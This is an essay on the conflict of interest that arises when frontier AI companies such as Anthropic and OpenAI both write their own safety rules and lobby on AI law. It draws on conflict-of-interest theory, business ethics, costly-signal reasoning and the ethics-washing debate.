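# AI companies as self-regulators and lobbyists: the conflict of interest in AI governance

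## The two roles of a frontier AI company

A frontier AI developer builds artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies have two roles in governing their own technology. They set ethical limits for themselves, some stricter than any law requires, and they try to shape the laws that will bind them and their competitors.

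Companies often perform both roles in a single document. When it announced the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and wrote in the same post that it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". Banks, drug makers and film studios have also long written codes of conduct and employed lobbyists. The AI case is harder because outsiders have trouble checking what the companies claim, and the developers are unsure how dangerous their own models are. Legislators who want to know whether a model is safe have to rely partly on the company that sells it, but Anthropic conceded that the science of testing models cannot yet give decisive answers.

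### The companies and their investors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they worried that OpenAI was losing its focus on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Greg Brockman is its president. Google builds its models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is also a frontier developer. So is xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon develop models and rent computing power to other developers. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and many of the other companies train their models on its hardware.

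These companies disagree about regulation. OpenAI thinks that only the federal government should regulate AI in the United States, while Anthropic asks for stricter rules and supports laws passed by states such as California and New York. Their leaders also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In September 2026, Amodei called on the leading firms to slow down, and Musk and Altman wanted to let safety measures catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the fear of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

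Investors in AI companies are also involved in politics. The most active is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that holds a stake in OpenAI. It profits if AI companies do well, but it has not signed any of the government pledges described below.

### Limits the companies set for themselves

Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry writes for and applies to itself. Ethical autonomy is a company's freedom to set and apply its own ethical limits beyond what the law requires. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document on how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union, and explained that a separate policy covers "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Those practices are an exercise of ethical autonomy, and OpenAI could drop them without breaking those laws.

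The oldest form is the statement of ethical principles. In June 2018, Google published seven objectives for its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The announcement followed months of controversy over Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google called its principles "concrete standards", but they left much to its own judgment. For example, where a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google would proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

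A usage policy governs what customers may do with a model, and the company is responsible for enforcing it. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its terms of service would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and that it would monitor for violations, according to Fortune (2025).

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Under such a framework, a developer describes a way its model might do severe harm, picks the level of ability at which that harm becomes realistic, tests new models for that ability, and adds safeguards if a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help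 people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against this kind of misuse, including software that screens requests and answers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the framework's highest level, in a coming model called Astra.

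Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve such policies, found that commitments were often so vague that a reader could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its promises.

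Companies have also made promises directly to governments. These are the clearest examples of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, they promised to let independent experts help test their systems before release, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the average signatory about half marks and point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises and that voluntary measures carry no penalty for a breach.

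In a second pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds of intolerable risk. The strongest promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The company sets those thresholds itself, with input from governments "as appropriate".

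The heads of six companies signed the newest pledge with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. The accord is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under it, the companies should adopt internal controls, build a team to monitor those controls, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) in Hürriyet Daily News.

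Most of the large developers have taken part in nearly all of this:

| Company | White House pledge, 2023 | Original signer at Seoul, 2024 | Safety framework by December 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
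| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### How the companies shape law

Political influence covers whatever a company does to shape law and its enforcement. The most familiar kind is lobbying, in which a company's staff or hired agents press its case with officials. American companies must disclose their federal lobbying every quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) describes filings for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic listed a children's online safety bill, export controls, and a proposal to make data center companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce and State Departments, among others, about cybersecurity testing, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share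 information. The antitrust item shows that the two roles can be hard to separate, since rivals that want to cooperate on safety may need legal protection to do so. Lobbying by these firms is growing fast, though *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, notes that some of them favor more oversight.

Election spending runs mostly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, who donated personally. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund as a company, wants stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the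 groups are independent of them. Each network spent millions on a Democratic primary in Manhattan in which Alex Bores was a candidate. Bores had sponsored a New York law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Public First supported him, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost.

Companies also influence policy by giving expert advice. Anthropic originally planned to use its safety framework to gather evidence about dangerous capabilities as its models reached each threshold, and to urge governments to act on that evidence. It now also intends to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that grow stricter as the risk increases. Such advice may be exactly what legislators need, but it comes from a company with a stake in what they decide, and no spending figure shows how much of it companies give.

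Companies can also influence regulation less visibly, through technical standards. A standard is an agreed specification, such as a common method for marking an image as AI-generated. The signatories of the 2023 White House pledge promised to work with "standards-setting bodies" on that problem, as ANSI (2023), the American standards institute, reported. At Seoul, the companies committed to contribute to international standards on assessing and reducing AI risk. The signatories of the 2026 accord will meet regularly to set best practices for the industry. Lawmakers and courts often use such norms to decide what counts as reasonable care, so the people who draft a standard may end up shaping the law.

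Finally, companies and their political groups recruit former officials, who know how government works and whom to call. Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, co-founded the Anthropic-backed political group that supported his successor, Celeste Maloy, in her 2026 primary. Her opponent questioned whether Stewart was "still really controlling that seat". This is a borderline case of recruitment, because Stewart helped found the group and did not take a job at Anthropic.

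### Terms for judging the two roles

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as profit, could improperly influence a judgment that should serve a primary one, such as public safety. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict of interest even if she rules fairly. An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides whether its new model has crossed a danger threshold and a profitable launch depends on the answer.

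Ethics washing means displaying ethical principles to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A company would be ethics washing if it published a list of values and appointed an advisory board, then built exactly what it would have built anyway. Wang and her colleagues similarly warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action.

The opposite of such cheap talk is a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere company would find it too expensive to imitate. OpenAI may have sent one on September 28, 2026, when it held back its Astra 6.1 model because the model did not meet safety standards in internal tests. A delay reduces sales and gives rivals time. But OpenAI announced the delay a day before the White House meeting on self-regulation, when a show of restraint was worth more than usual, so an insincere company might have done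 the same.

Economists and lawyers use the word "preemption" differently. Economists say that an industry preempts regulation when it uses voluntary rules to prevent binding ones. From here on, "forestalling" refers to this practice. The 2026 accord is a likely example. Eastland wrote in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it "seeks to sidestep new government rules", though the accord's text leaves room for turning the steps into law later. Forestalling differs from ethics washing because a company can keep every promise it makes and still use those promises to avoid a stricter law.

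Here, "preemption" has its legal meaning of a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework that would preempt state AI laws. If Congress adopted it, California could lose the power to enforce its own rules on frontier developers. A company that favors federal preemption is asking for one law in place of many, whereas a company trying to forestall regulation hopes for no new law, or a milder one. If the single federal law is weak enough, both strategies leave the company with much the same freedom.

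Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. It would be capture, for example, if the largest developers persuaded a legislature to require a license that did nothing for safety and was too expensive for any small rival. Heavy spending alone is not capture, because it does not always produce the outcome the spender wants. Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

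### From principles to election money

Corporate AI principles became prominent around 2018, when Google published its list. Companies then made promises to governments in the White House pledge of July 2023, which eight more companies joined that September, and the Seoul pledge of May 2024. Next, governments began to write binding rules that resembled the companies' own policies. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union issued a code of practice with similar requirements under its AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, became law in December 2025, and California's law took effect the next month. In 2026 the industry spent heavily on politics, the September accord returned to voluntary promises, and in November voters gave both houses of Congress to the Democrats, many of whom had promised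 to investigate technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

This history leaves three questions open. Are the commitments sincere, or would the companies abandon them once they became expensive? When do commitments and lobbying reinforce each other, so that a good safety record gives a company more say over the law, or more say over the law lets it promise less? Have the companies captured regulation, or merely taken part in making it?

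## Why holding both roles is called a conflict of interest

### A risky situation, not an accusation

Medical journals began to take conflicts of interest seriously in the 1980s, when studies described doctors who accepted gifts from drug companies or referred patients to businesses they partly owned. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson complained that the concept was still poorly understood. His definition separates the primary interest that a professional judgment should serve, such as a patient's welfare, from a secondary interest that may unduly influence that judgment, such as financial gain.

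On this account, professional duty determines the primary interest. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, since doctors have to earn a living, and it becomes a problem only when it carries too much weight in a decision. Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money because it is easier to measure than ambition or loyalty, which can distort judgment just as badly.

Thompson treats a conflict of interest as a situation rather than an act, so even a judge who rules fairly can have one. The US National Academies, building on Thompson's work, made this explicit by defining a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. Saying that an AI company has a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse it of wrongdoing, and the company cannot disprove the conflict by pointing to its honest decisions.

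Conflict-of-interest rules can be too strict. Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung discuss an education economist who could not work on federal student loan policy under such rules because she, like tens of millions of Americans, had student debt. According to a summary by Harvard's Ash Center, they argue that rules like this discredit reasonable ones and discourage capable people from public service. A rule against consulting anyone with a financial stake in AI would similarly exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they work for the companies that build them.

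Thompson was writing about professionals, and his definition fits a company less obviously. A doctor's primary interest is settled in advance, whereas the managers of a frontier AI developer owe duties to shareholders and many also claim a public mission. If profit is their primary interest, concern for the public becomes a secondary one, and a manager who delays a lucrative model out of that concern is letting a secondary interest sway a judgment she owes to shareholders.

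The difficulty eases if one considers the purpose of a particular judgment instead of the purpose of the company. A firm that asks Congress for a tax cut has no conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, because nobody relies on it for impartial advice about taxes. But other people's safety may depend on a developer's judgment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon, or on its advice to a legislature about which tests would detect that ability, and they often cannot check either one. The developer's position is then close to the doctor's, and a company that advertises a public mission invites this reliance. Where a company argues openly for its own interests, any complaint against it has to rest on other grounds, several of which business ethicists have proposed.

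### Profit and the rules of the game

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that companies should not set themselves social goals. He reasoned that an executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than the company's interest justifies is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. In Friedman's view, he is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments with separated powers. The unelected executive becomes "legislator, executive and jurist" at once.

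By this reasoning, a developer that withholds a profitable model because of its own safety threshold is taxing its investors for a purpose that no electorate approved. Friedman allowed two exceptions. If restraint pays for itself, for example by protecting the company's reputation, he would call it self-interest under a "cloak" of social responsibility. If owners found an organization for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital, its managers should serve that purpose. Neither exception covers unprofitable restraint by a company whose investors expect a return.

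Friedman also doubted that executives were competent to pursue social goals, since running a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation. This part of his argument is weaker for AI, because developers know more about their models than almost anyone else. However, developers can know how a model behaves without knowing how much risk the public should accept.

Friedman wanted companies to seek profit within the "rules of the game". *CSR Needs CPR* (Lyon, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) calls him naive for ignoring the part that business leaders play in writing those rules, which is the main gap in his position. The paper puts American business spending on lobbying at roughly $2.6 billion a year. If a weaker law would raise profits, an executive who follows Friedman seems to have a duty to lobby for it. Some defenders of lobbying accept this and say companies should pursue their interests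 in politics as they do in the market. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, argued instead that society lets companies pursue profit in the market on the understanding that they stay out of politics.

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a position between these two. Competition permits behavior that would be unacceptable elsewhere, such as trying to take away a rival's livelihood. Society tolerates it because competitive markets tend toward efficiency, a state in which no change could help one person without hurting another. Markets fall short of efficiency when a factory's pollution harms its neighbors, when sellers know much more than buyers, or when one firm dominates. Economists call these cases market failures, and Heath argues that companies should not profit from them, even where the law allows it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Morality, Competition, and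 the Firm* lists duties he assigns to companies, including not opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections and not erecting barriers that keep new competitors out.

Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, extends this reasoning to lobbying with a hypothetical example from the writer Daniel Finn. Universities in the northern United States lobby for a rule that college hockey teams may practice only outdoors, on natural ice, which would restore the advantage they had before artificial rinks. The universities' freedom to play as hard as they like under the existing rules does not extend to rewriting the rules so that they win. Néron also thinks that companies must help regulators design corrective rules, at least by supplying information, because regulators could hardly write good ones without it.

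An accident with an AI model could hurt people who never bought it, and customers cannot easily inspect what they are buying. Under Heath's standard, a developer therefore should not lobby against a well-designed law that addresses either problem. It also should not lobby for a licensing requirement whose only effect is to exclude smaller rivals. It may support a good law in order to make money, because Heath objects only to certain ways of pursuing profit.

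But people disagree about which laws correct a market failure and which create one. Critics condemn much lobbying as rent-seeking, which means seeking gains from government favors instead of from the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry points out that even textbook cases can be disputed, since a corn subsidy might also protect a nation's food supply. The two super PAC networks that fought over AI in 2026 could both say they were defending an efficient market, one against needless rules and the other against unpriced risks. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* adds that harmful rent-seeking is a failure of government, so Heath misdescribes the problem.

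In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue object that Heath's approach would permit significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. They also argue that in real markets it is too demanding of companies if efficiency is the goal, and not demanding enough if it isn't. Their first objection matters most for AI. Google's 2018 promise not to build certain surveillance tools was about people's rights, which a theory based on efficiency barely addresses.

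### Companies that govern

Other scholars start from cases where the state does too little. *The new political role of business in a globalized world* (Scherer and Palazzo, 2011) argues that under globalization, governments and companies no longer divide their work in the old way, with governments providing public goods and companies only making money. *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) includes in its definition of the term responsible business activities that supply public goods where public authorities are unable or unwilling to do so. For example, after a garment factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, multinational clothing companies, not the government, introduced new building codes and a system for enforcing them. The 2016 paper contrasts such activities with ordinary lobbying,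 through which a company pursues its own advantage.

AI safety frameworks fit the pattern, since Anthropic published the first one two years before California required them. If companies had waited for legislatures, there would have been no public thresholds in the meantime. But this justification holds only if the companies did not help create the gap, so a developer that lobbies against binding rules cannot cite their absence as its reason for governing itself.

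In *Accountable to Whom?*, Hussain and Moriarty (2018) argue that companies in a democracy should be "functionaries" who answer to the people their decisions affect. They think Scherer and Palazzo give companies the wrong job by treating them as "supervising authorities", who take part in holding others to account. Hussain and Moriarty would remove companies from this kind of policymaking and reserve it for groups that represent people politically. People join or leave a company mainly for economic reasons, but they join or leave the American Civil Liberties Union because of its politics, which gives it some claim to speak for them.

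Hussain and Moriarty argue that market competition presses companies to make profits, and therefore to advocate profitable policies whether or not these serve the common good. Their argument does not depend on unequal power. An AI company would still face this pressure in a forum whose strict rules gave it one vote among fifty, the same as every other participant.

Their case is weaker where a company's members do share a political purpose. They acknowledge that some people work for or invest in a firm partly because of its values, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a disagreement about safety. But shared values inside a company do not make it accountable to people outside it, and the company still has to keep to those values under the same competition. Legislators might also lose information if companies had no part in policymaking. The distinction between functionaries and authorities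 suggests an answer, since a company can give evidence without having a say in the decision.

### Good conduct and contrary lobbying

A company may behave well in its own operations and still lobby for laws that let every company behave badly. *Deliberative Lobbying* (Lock and Seele, 2016) starts from such a mismatch in the food industry. Some researchers want to exclude food and drink companies from public health policy because their lobbying undermines it, while theorists of corporate responsibility ask companies to help solve public problems. To resolve this, Lock and Seele propose that companies disclose what they are lobbying for, answer for it publicly, and work toward a shared view of regulation with the people it affects.

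This depends on companies being willing to change their minds. Sabadoz and Singer acknowledge in *Talk Ain't Cheap* (2017) that critics had already called the literature on corporate deliberation too optimistic about the profit motive. A developer could hold open meetings on a bill with its position already fixed. Lock and Seele themselves later argued in *Politicized CSR* (2018) that companies use corporate social responsibility instrumentally in lobbying. A good reputation can give a company access to policymakers that money alone would not.

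Lyon and his colleagues argue that a company's lobbying may affect the environment more than anything it does in its own factories, so anyone who rates companies on their responsibility should also rate their political activity. For example, the chief executives of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris climate agreement, while their companies supported a lobbying group that wanted the country to leave. Lyon and his colleagues ask companies to disclose their political activity, make it consistent with their public statements, and support laws that would let them act responsibly without a competitive disadvantage.

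An AI developer would fail this test if it published a safety framework and then paid an industry group to fight a law requiring one. But Lyon and his colleagues concede that nobody can realistically expect a company to support a law that hurts it significantly, or a coal company to campaign against coal mining. They therefore expect consistency mostly on laws that would do a company little harm. The important disputes over AI may be about expensive measures, such as delaying a model for months, where the standard would require little of developers.

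### The case for speaking up

Companies have a serious defense of their political role. Citizens have a right to speak and petition their government, alone or in groups. Whether that right extends to corporations is disputed, but in 2010 the US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that the government may not restrict independent political spending by corporations. Another argument goes back to James Madison, who thought many competing interests would keep any one from dominating. Lobbying can also improve laws by informing the people who write them. Néron quotes John F. Kennedy, who as a senator described lobbyists as "expert technicians" able to explain difficult subjects clearly.

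For AI, the argument from knowledge is the strongest of these, and it can imply that companies have a duty to take part in politics as well as a right. Many ethicists hold that anyone with the knowledge and means to reduce a serious danger ought to do so if it doesn't require too great a sacrifice. A developer may be the first to learn, from its own tests, that a model can do something dangerous. If it followed Reich's advice and stayed out of politics, it would avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but legislators might write a law without knowing about the danger, which could be worse.

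The usual objection is that wealthy companies have more political power than ordinary people. When Indiana passed a law that seemed to let employers discriminate against gay and transgender people, the software company Salesforce canceled plans to expand in the state. Indiana soon announced that the law gave employers no such freedom. An ordinary resident who threatened to move away would have changed nothing. The objection applies even when many people welcome the outcome, as they did in Indiana, so it applies equally to a wealthy AI company that lobbies for safety.

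The argument that AI companies should hold both roles because of what they know also justifies less than they may want it to. It supports publishing test results and answering legislators' questions. It gives much weaker support to drafting a bill, and almost none to paying for advertisements against a candidate, because lawmakers learn nothing from those advertisements about how a model behaves.

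Governments can create conflicts of interest themselves. Denmark's finance minister chose Microsoft's general manager for Denmark and Iceland to head a board that advised the government on digitalization. She owed the Danish public impartial judgment about technology while working for a company that sold it. This was a conflict of interest as Thompson defined it, even if her advice was excellent.

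Legislators could look to universities for a second opinion, but many academics depend on the industry too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares large technology companies' involvement in academic AI ethics with the tobacco industry's interference in health research, and describes a significant conflict of interest that many in the field ignore. The comparison establishes a similar risk, not similar misconduct. Researchers who take a company's money can still criticize it, but they may drift unintentionally toward questions their sponsor finds comfortable, such as how to remove bias from a product instead of whether anyone should sell it.

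### When mission and profit point the same way

An imaginary developer, Alder, spends $50 million a year on software to stop its model from helping people make weapons. Its rival, Birch, spends nothing on such software and can charge lower prices. Alder supports a legislator's proposal to require both companies to install it. The law would cost Alder almost nothing new and Birch about $50 million a year. If the software works, the law would also make the public safer.

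Alder's executives say that they support the law because it will prevent attacks. Birch's say that Alder wants to raise a competitor's costs. Alder's support cannot settle the argument, because both explanations predict it. In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

Pr(Alder supports the law | it cares only about safety) / Pr(Alder supports the law | it cares only about profit).

If both probabilities are close to 1, so is the ratio, and an observer who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should still think so afterward. The evidence would shift the observer's view somewhat if a purely profit-seeking Alder had reason to hesitate, for instance because it feared that one law would lead to stricter ones. The observer could learn much more only from a choice where mission and profit favored different actions. Birch's opposition is just as hard to interpret, because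 the company may want to save $50 million or may sincerely believe that the software does not work.

The same ambiguity appears in climate politics. Lyon and his colleagues report that companies with very high or very low emissions per dollar of output are the most likely to lobby on climate. They guess that the low emitters want stricter rules because these would burden their competitors more. The *Wall Street Journal* has derided companies that favored carbon trading as "Kyoto capitalists" who pass the costs on to others, but Lyon and his colleagues would encourage such support because it removes the penalty for behaving well.

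The ethical theories also disagree about Alder. Friedman would expect its managers to support the law if that served the shareholders. Néron would approve of its support as long as the law corrected a real market failure, whatever Alder's motive. Hussain and Moriarty would say Alder should have no share in making the policy, even if its motives were pure, because it does not represent the people the law would affect.

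California's SB 53 resembles this case, except that Anthropic's largest rivals, like Anthropic itself, had already published safety frameworks when it backed the law. The law therefore gave Anthropic less of an advantage over them than Alder would gain over Birch, which weakens the suspicion that it acted for profit. But the duty to publish a framework also required little new work from Anthropic, so its support doesn't prove much about its sincerity.

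Even when a law would serve both Alder's mission and its profits, the requirements that best serve each may differ. Suppose the bill has to specify how good the software must be. The best standard for Alder's mission is whichever one best prevents attacks, but Alder would profit most from a standard that its existing software already meets. The conflict of interest can do the most harm if only Alder's engineers have tested the alternatives, because the legislator then has to take their word for which standard is best.

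## How to tell a sincere commitment from a strategic one

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A legislator who cannot check Alder's claims about its software can still watch what the company does. Economists who study signaling ask which actions reveal something an observer cannot see directly. In the 1970s Michael Spence used the example of hiring. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, the degree identifies them even if they learned nothing useful.

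Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and binds nobody. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a developer warns its customers about a bug. It is least informative when the speaker would gain by misleading the listener, as a developer might when it tells a regulator that a profitable model is safe.

A costly signal can help in such cases, but it has to cost an insincere company more than it is worth. Suppose that delaying a risky model would cost a company $100 million in sales and earn it $60 million in goodwill. A strategic company, which cares only about profit, would not delay. A sincere company that also valued avoiding an accident at $70 million would, because $130 million is more than $100 million. In general, a delay distinguishes the two companies when

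goodwill < cost of delay < goodwill + value the sincere company puts on safety.

If a government contract raised the value of looking careful to $120 million, both companies would delay, and an observer couldn't tell which one was sincere. If the delay cost $200 million, neither would delay, so even the sincere company would break its promise.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an action should change an observer's mind. All the numbers here are invented. The observer starts by thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. The company then backs a convenient bill, which a sincere company would do with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.8. The chance that it is sincere becomes

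(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose that the company instead keeps a very costly promise, which a sincere company would do with probability 0.7 and a strategic one with probability 0.1. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88.

The sincere company is less likely to keep the costly promise than to back the bill, but keeping the promise is much stronger evidence of sincerity because so few strategic companies would do it. A company would have to back about 17 convenient bills to provide as much evidence as keeping one costly promise. Even that assumes each bill is an independent test, but the same motive probably explains the company's support for all 17.

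If the company breaks the costly promise, the chance that it is sincere falls to 25% rather than zero, because even sincere companies would break it 30% of the time.

Much of the disagreement about real companies is over the 0.1 probability that a strategic company would keep the promise. A critic may think publicity is valuable enough to make that probability 0.4. Seeing the company keep the promise would then raise the critic's estimate of the chance that it is sincere to only about 64%.

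### Five tests

A promise is good evidence of sincerity if a strategic company would be unlikely to make and keep it. That suggests five things to look for.

**Is the promise specific?** A company that promises to "take safety seriously" can do almost anything and claim it kept its word. That is harder to do if it promised not to release a model that fails a named test. But a company can be specific about something trivial, and a sincere company may stay vague because nobody yet knows which tests matter.

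**Can outsiders check it?** If only the company sees the test results, it can break the promise in secret and keep the goodwill. But checks can mislead by measuring whatever is easiest to confirm. It is much easier for an auditor to establish that a safety committee exists than that it ever changed a decision.

**Is the commitment hard to revoke?** A company gives up little by making a promise it can withdraw just before keeping it becomes expensive. Developers can and do revise their safety frameworks. But even a sincere company needs some freedom to revise, because a rule written for one generation of models may be useless or harmful for the next. A commitment is easier to judge if we know who has to approve a change and whether the company is allowed to make one when a launch is already at stake.

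**Did the company keep the commitment when doing so hurt the company?** This is the most direct test, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models is a prominent possible example. But outsiders can see a lost contract more easily than the customers and recruits a company gained by losing it. Observers can also misread what a sacrifice shows. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Honoring the pledge would be good evidence that they do not mainly want personal wealth, but weaker evidence that they would slow down for safety, because the charities receive more if the company grows.

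**Does the company's lobbying match its commitment?** Lobbying usually attracts less attention than a public promise, so a strategic company has less reason to hide its aims there. If a company promises to admit outside testers and then quietly opposes a bill that would require them, it may want to keep the option of shutting them out, or it may think the bill is badly written. A company that supports the bill may still be acting strategically, because the law may also burden a rival, as in Alder's case.

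A company can be both sincere and strategic, though this section has so far treated the two as separate types. A head of research may want a safeguard because it prevents attacks, while the head of sales wants it because banks ask for it. The chief executive may have both reasons and not know which would prevail if they conflicted. It may therefore be more useful to ask how much a company would give up to keep a promise. That amount can change, for example when cautious employees leave or new investors arrive.

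### The ethics washing debate

The AI principles that companies published around 2018 did badly on most of these tests. They were vague, outsiders could not check them, and companies could change them at will. In 2018 Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued that companies were using ethics to escape regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made a similar complaint in 2019 about an expert group he belonged to, which advised the European Commission. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, and wrote that the group dropped the phrase after industry representatives objected. He called the resulting guidelines ethics washing.

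The philosopher Luciano Floridi called the use of digital ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation "ethics lobbying". Someone inspecting a company's conduct might not detect it.

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepted much of this criticism but warned in 2020 against what she called "ethics bashing". Some critics had come to treat ethics as merely corporate public relations and wanted to discard it in favor of law or politics. Bietti defended moral philosophy as a way of examining such questions, including whether a company should be doing its own ethics at all. Her warning seems right, because someone who says that a surveillance tool wrongs the people it monitors is making an ethical argument, even if the tool's maker has used the word "ethics" for public relations.

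Paul de Laat tested the charge in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021). He used existing inventories of AI principles, a web search and the membership of the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded coalition, to identify 24 companies that had committed to such principles and built their own AI. He left out Chinese companies, and also OpenAI because it had only recently begun selling products. He then searched for whatever each company had published about putting its principles into practice.

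Of the 24 companies De Laat studied, 14 had announced no concrete changes to how they governed AI, and half had produced no training materials or software tools for that purpose. Only SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind had both an internal ethics committee and a panel of outside advisers. Google, Microsoft and IBM stood out, however, for developing tools that detect bias in a model, help explain its predictions or protect its training data. They released many of these as open-source software. De Laat concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing did not apply to these three.

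He also doubted that the principles had delayed regulation, because from mid-2018 Microsoft, IBM and Google publicly accepted that governments would have to regulate AI. About ten of the 24 companies had endorsed regulation, mostly of high-risk uses. This evidence is weaker than his evidence about the tools, because a company can endorse regulation in general while working to soften a particular law, and public statements of support don't bind it to anything.

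Companies released real tools, but doing so took little sacrifice. De Laat notes that releasing them could attract customers and help make a company's own code the industry standard. Critics also complained that such tools present ethical problems as technical ones, so the answer is always to fix a system and never to do without it. De Laat thought it went too far to suggest that the tools therefore achieved almost nothing. But because he relied on what companies said about themselves, he could not tell whether any of them had halted a project for ethical reasons. The cases that became public did so through protest. Google ended its work on Project Maven after employees objected, and in December 2020 it fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after an argument over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

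Companies' vocabulary has since changed. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI can hardly be using a word as rare as "ethics" for show, but it could be using "safety" that way. A word count cannot settle whether it is, because a company that worked hard on safety would also write about it often.

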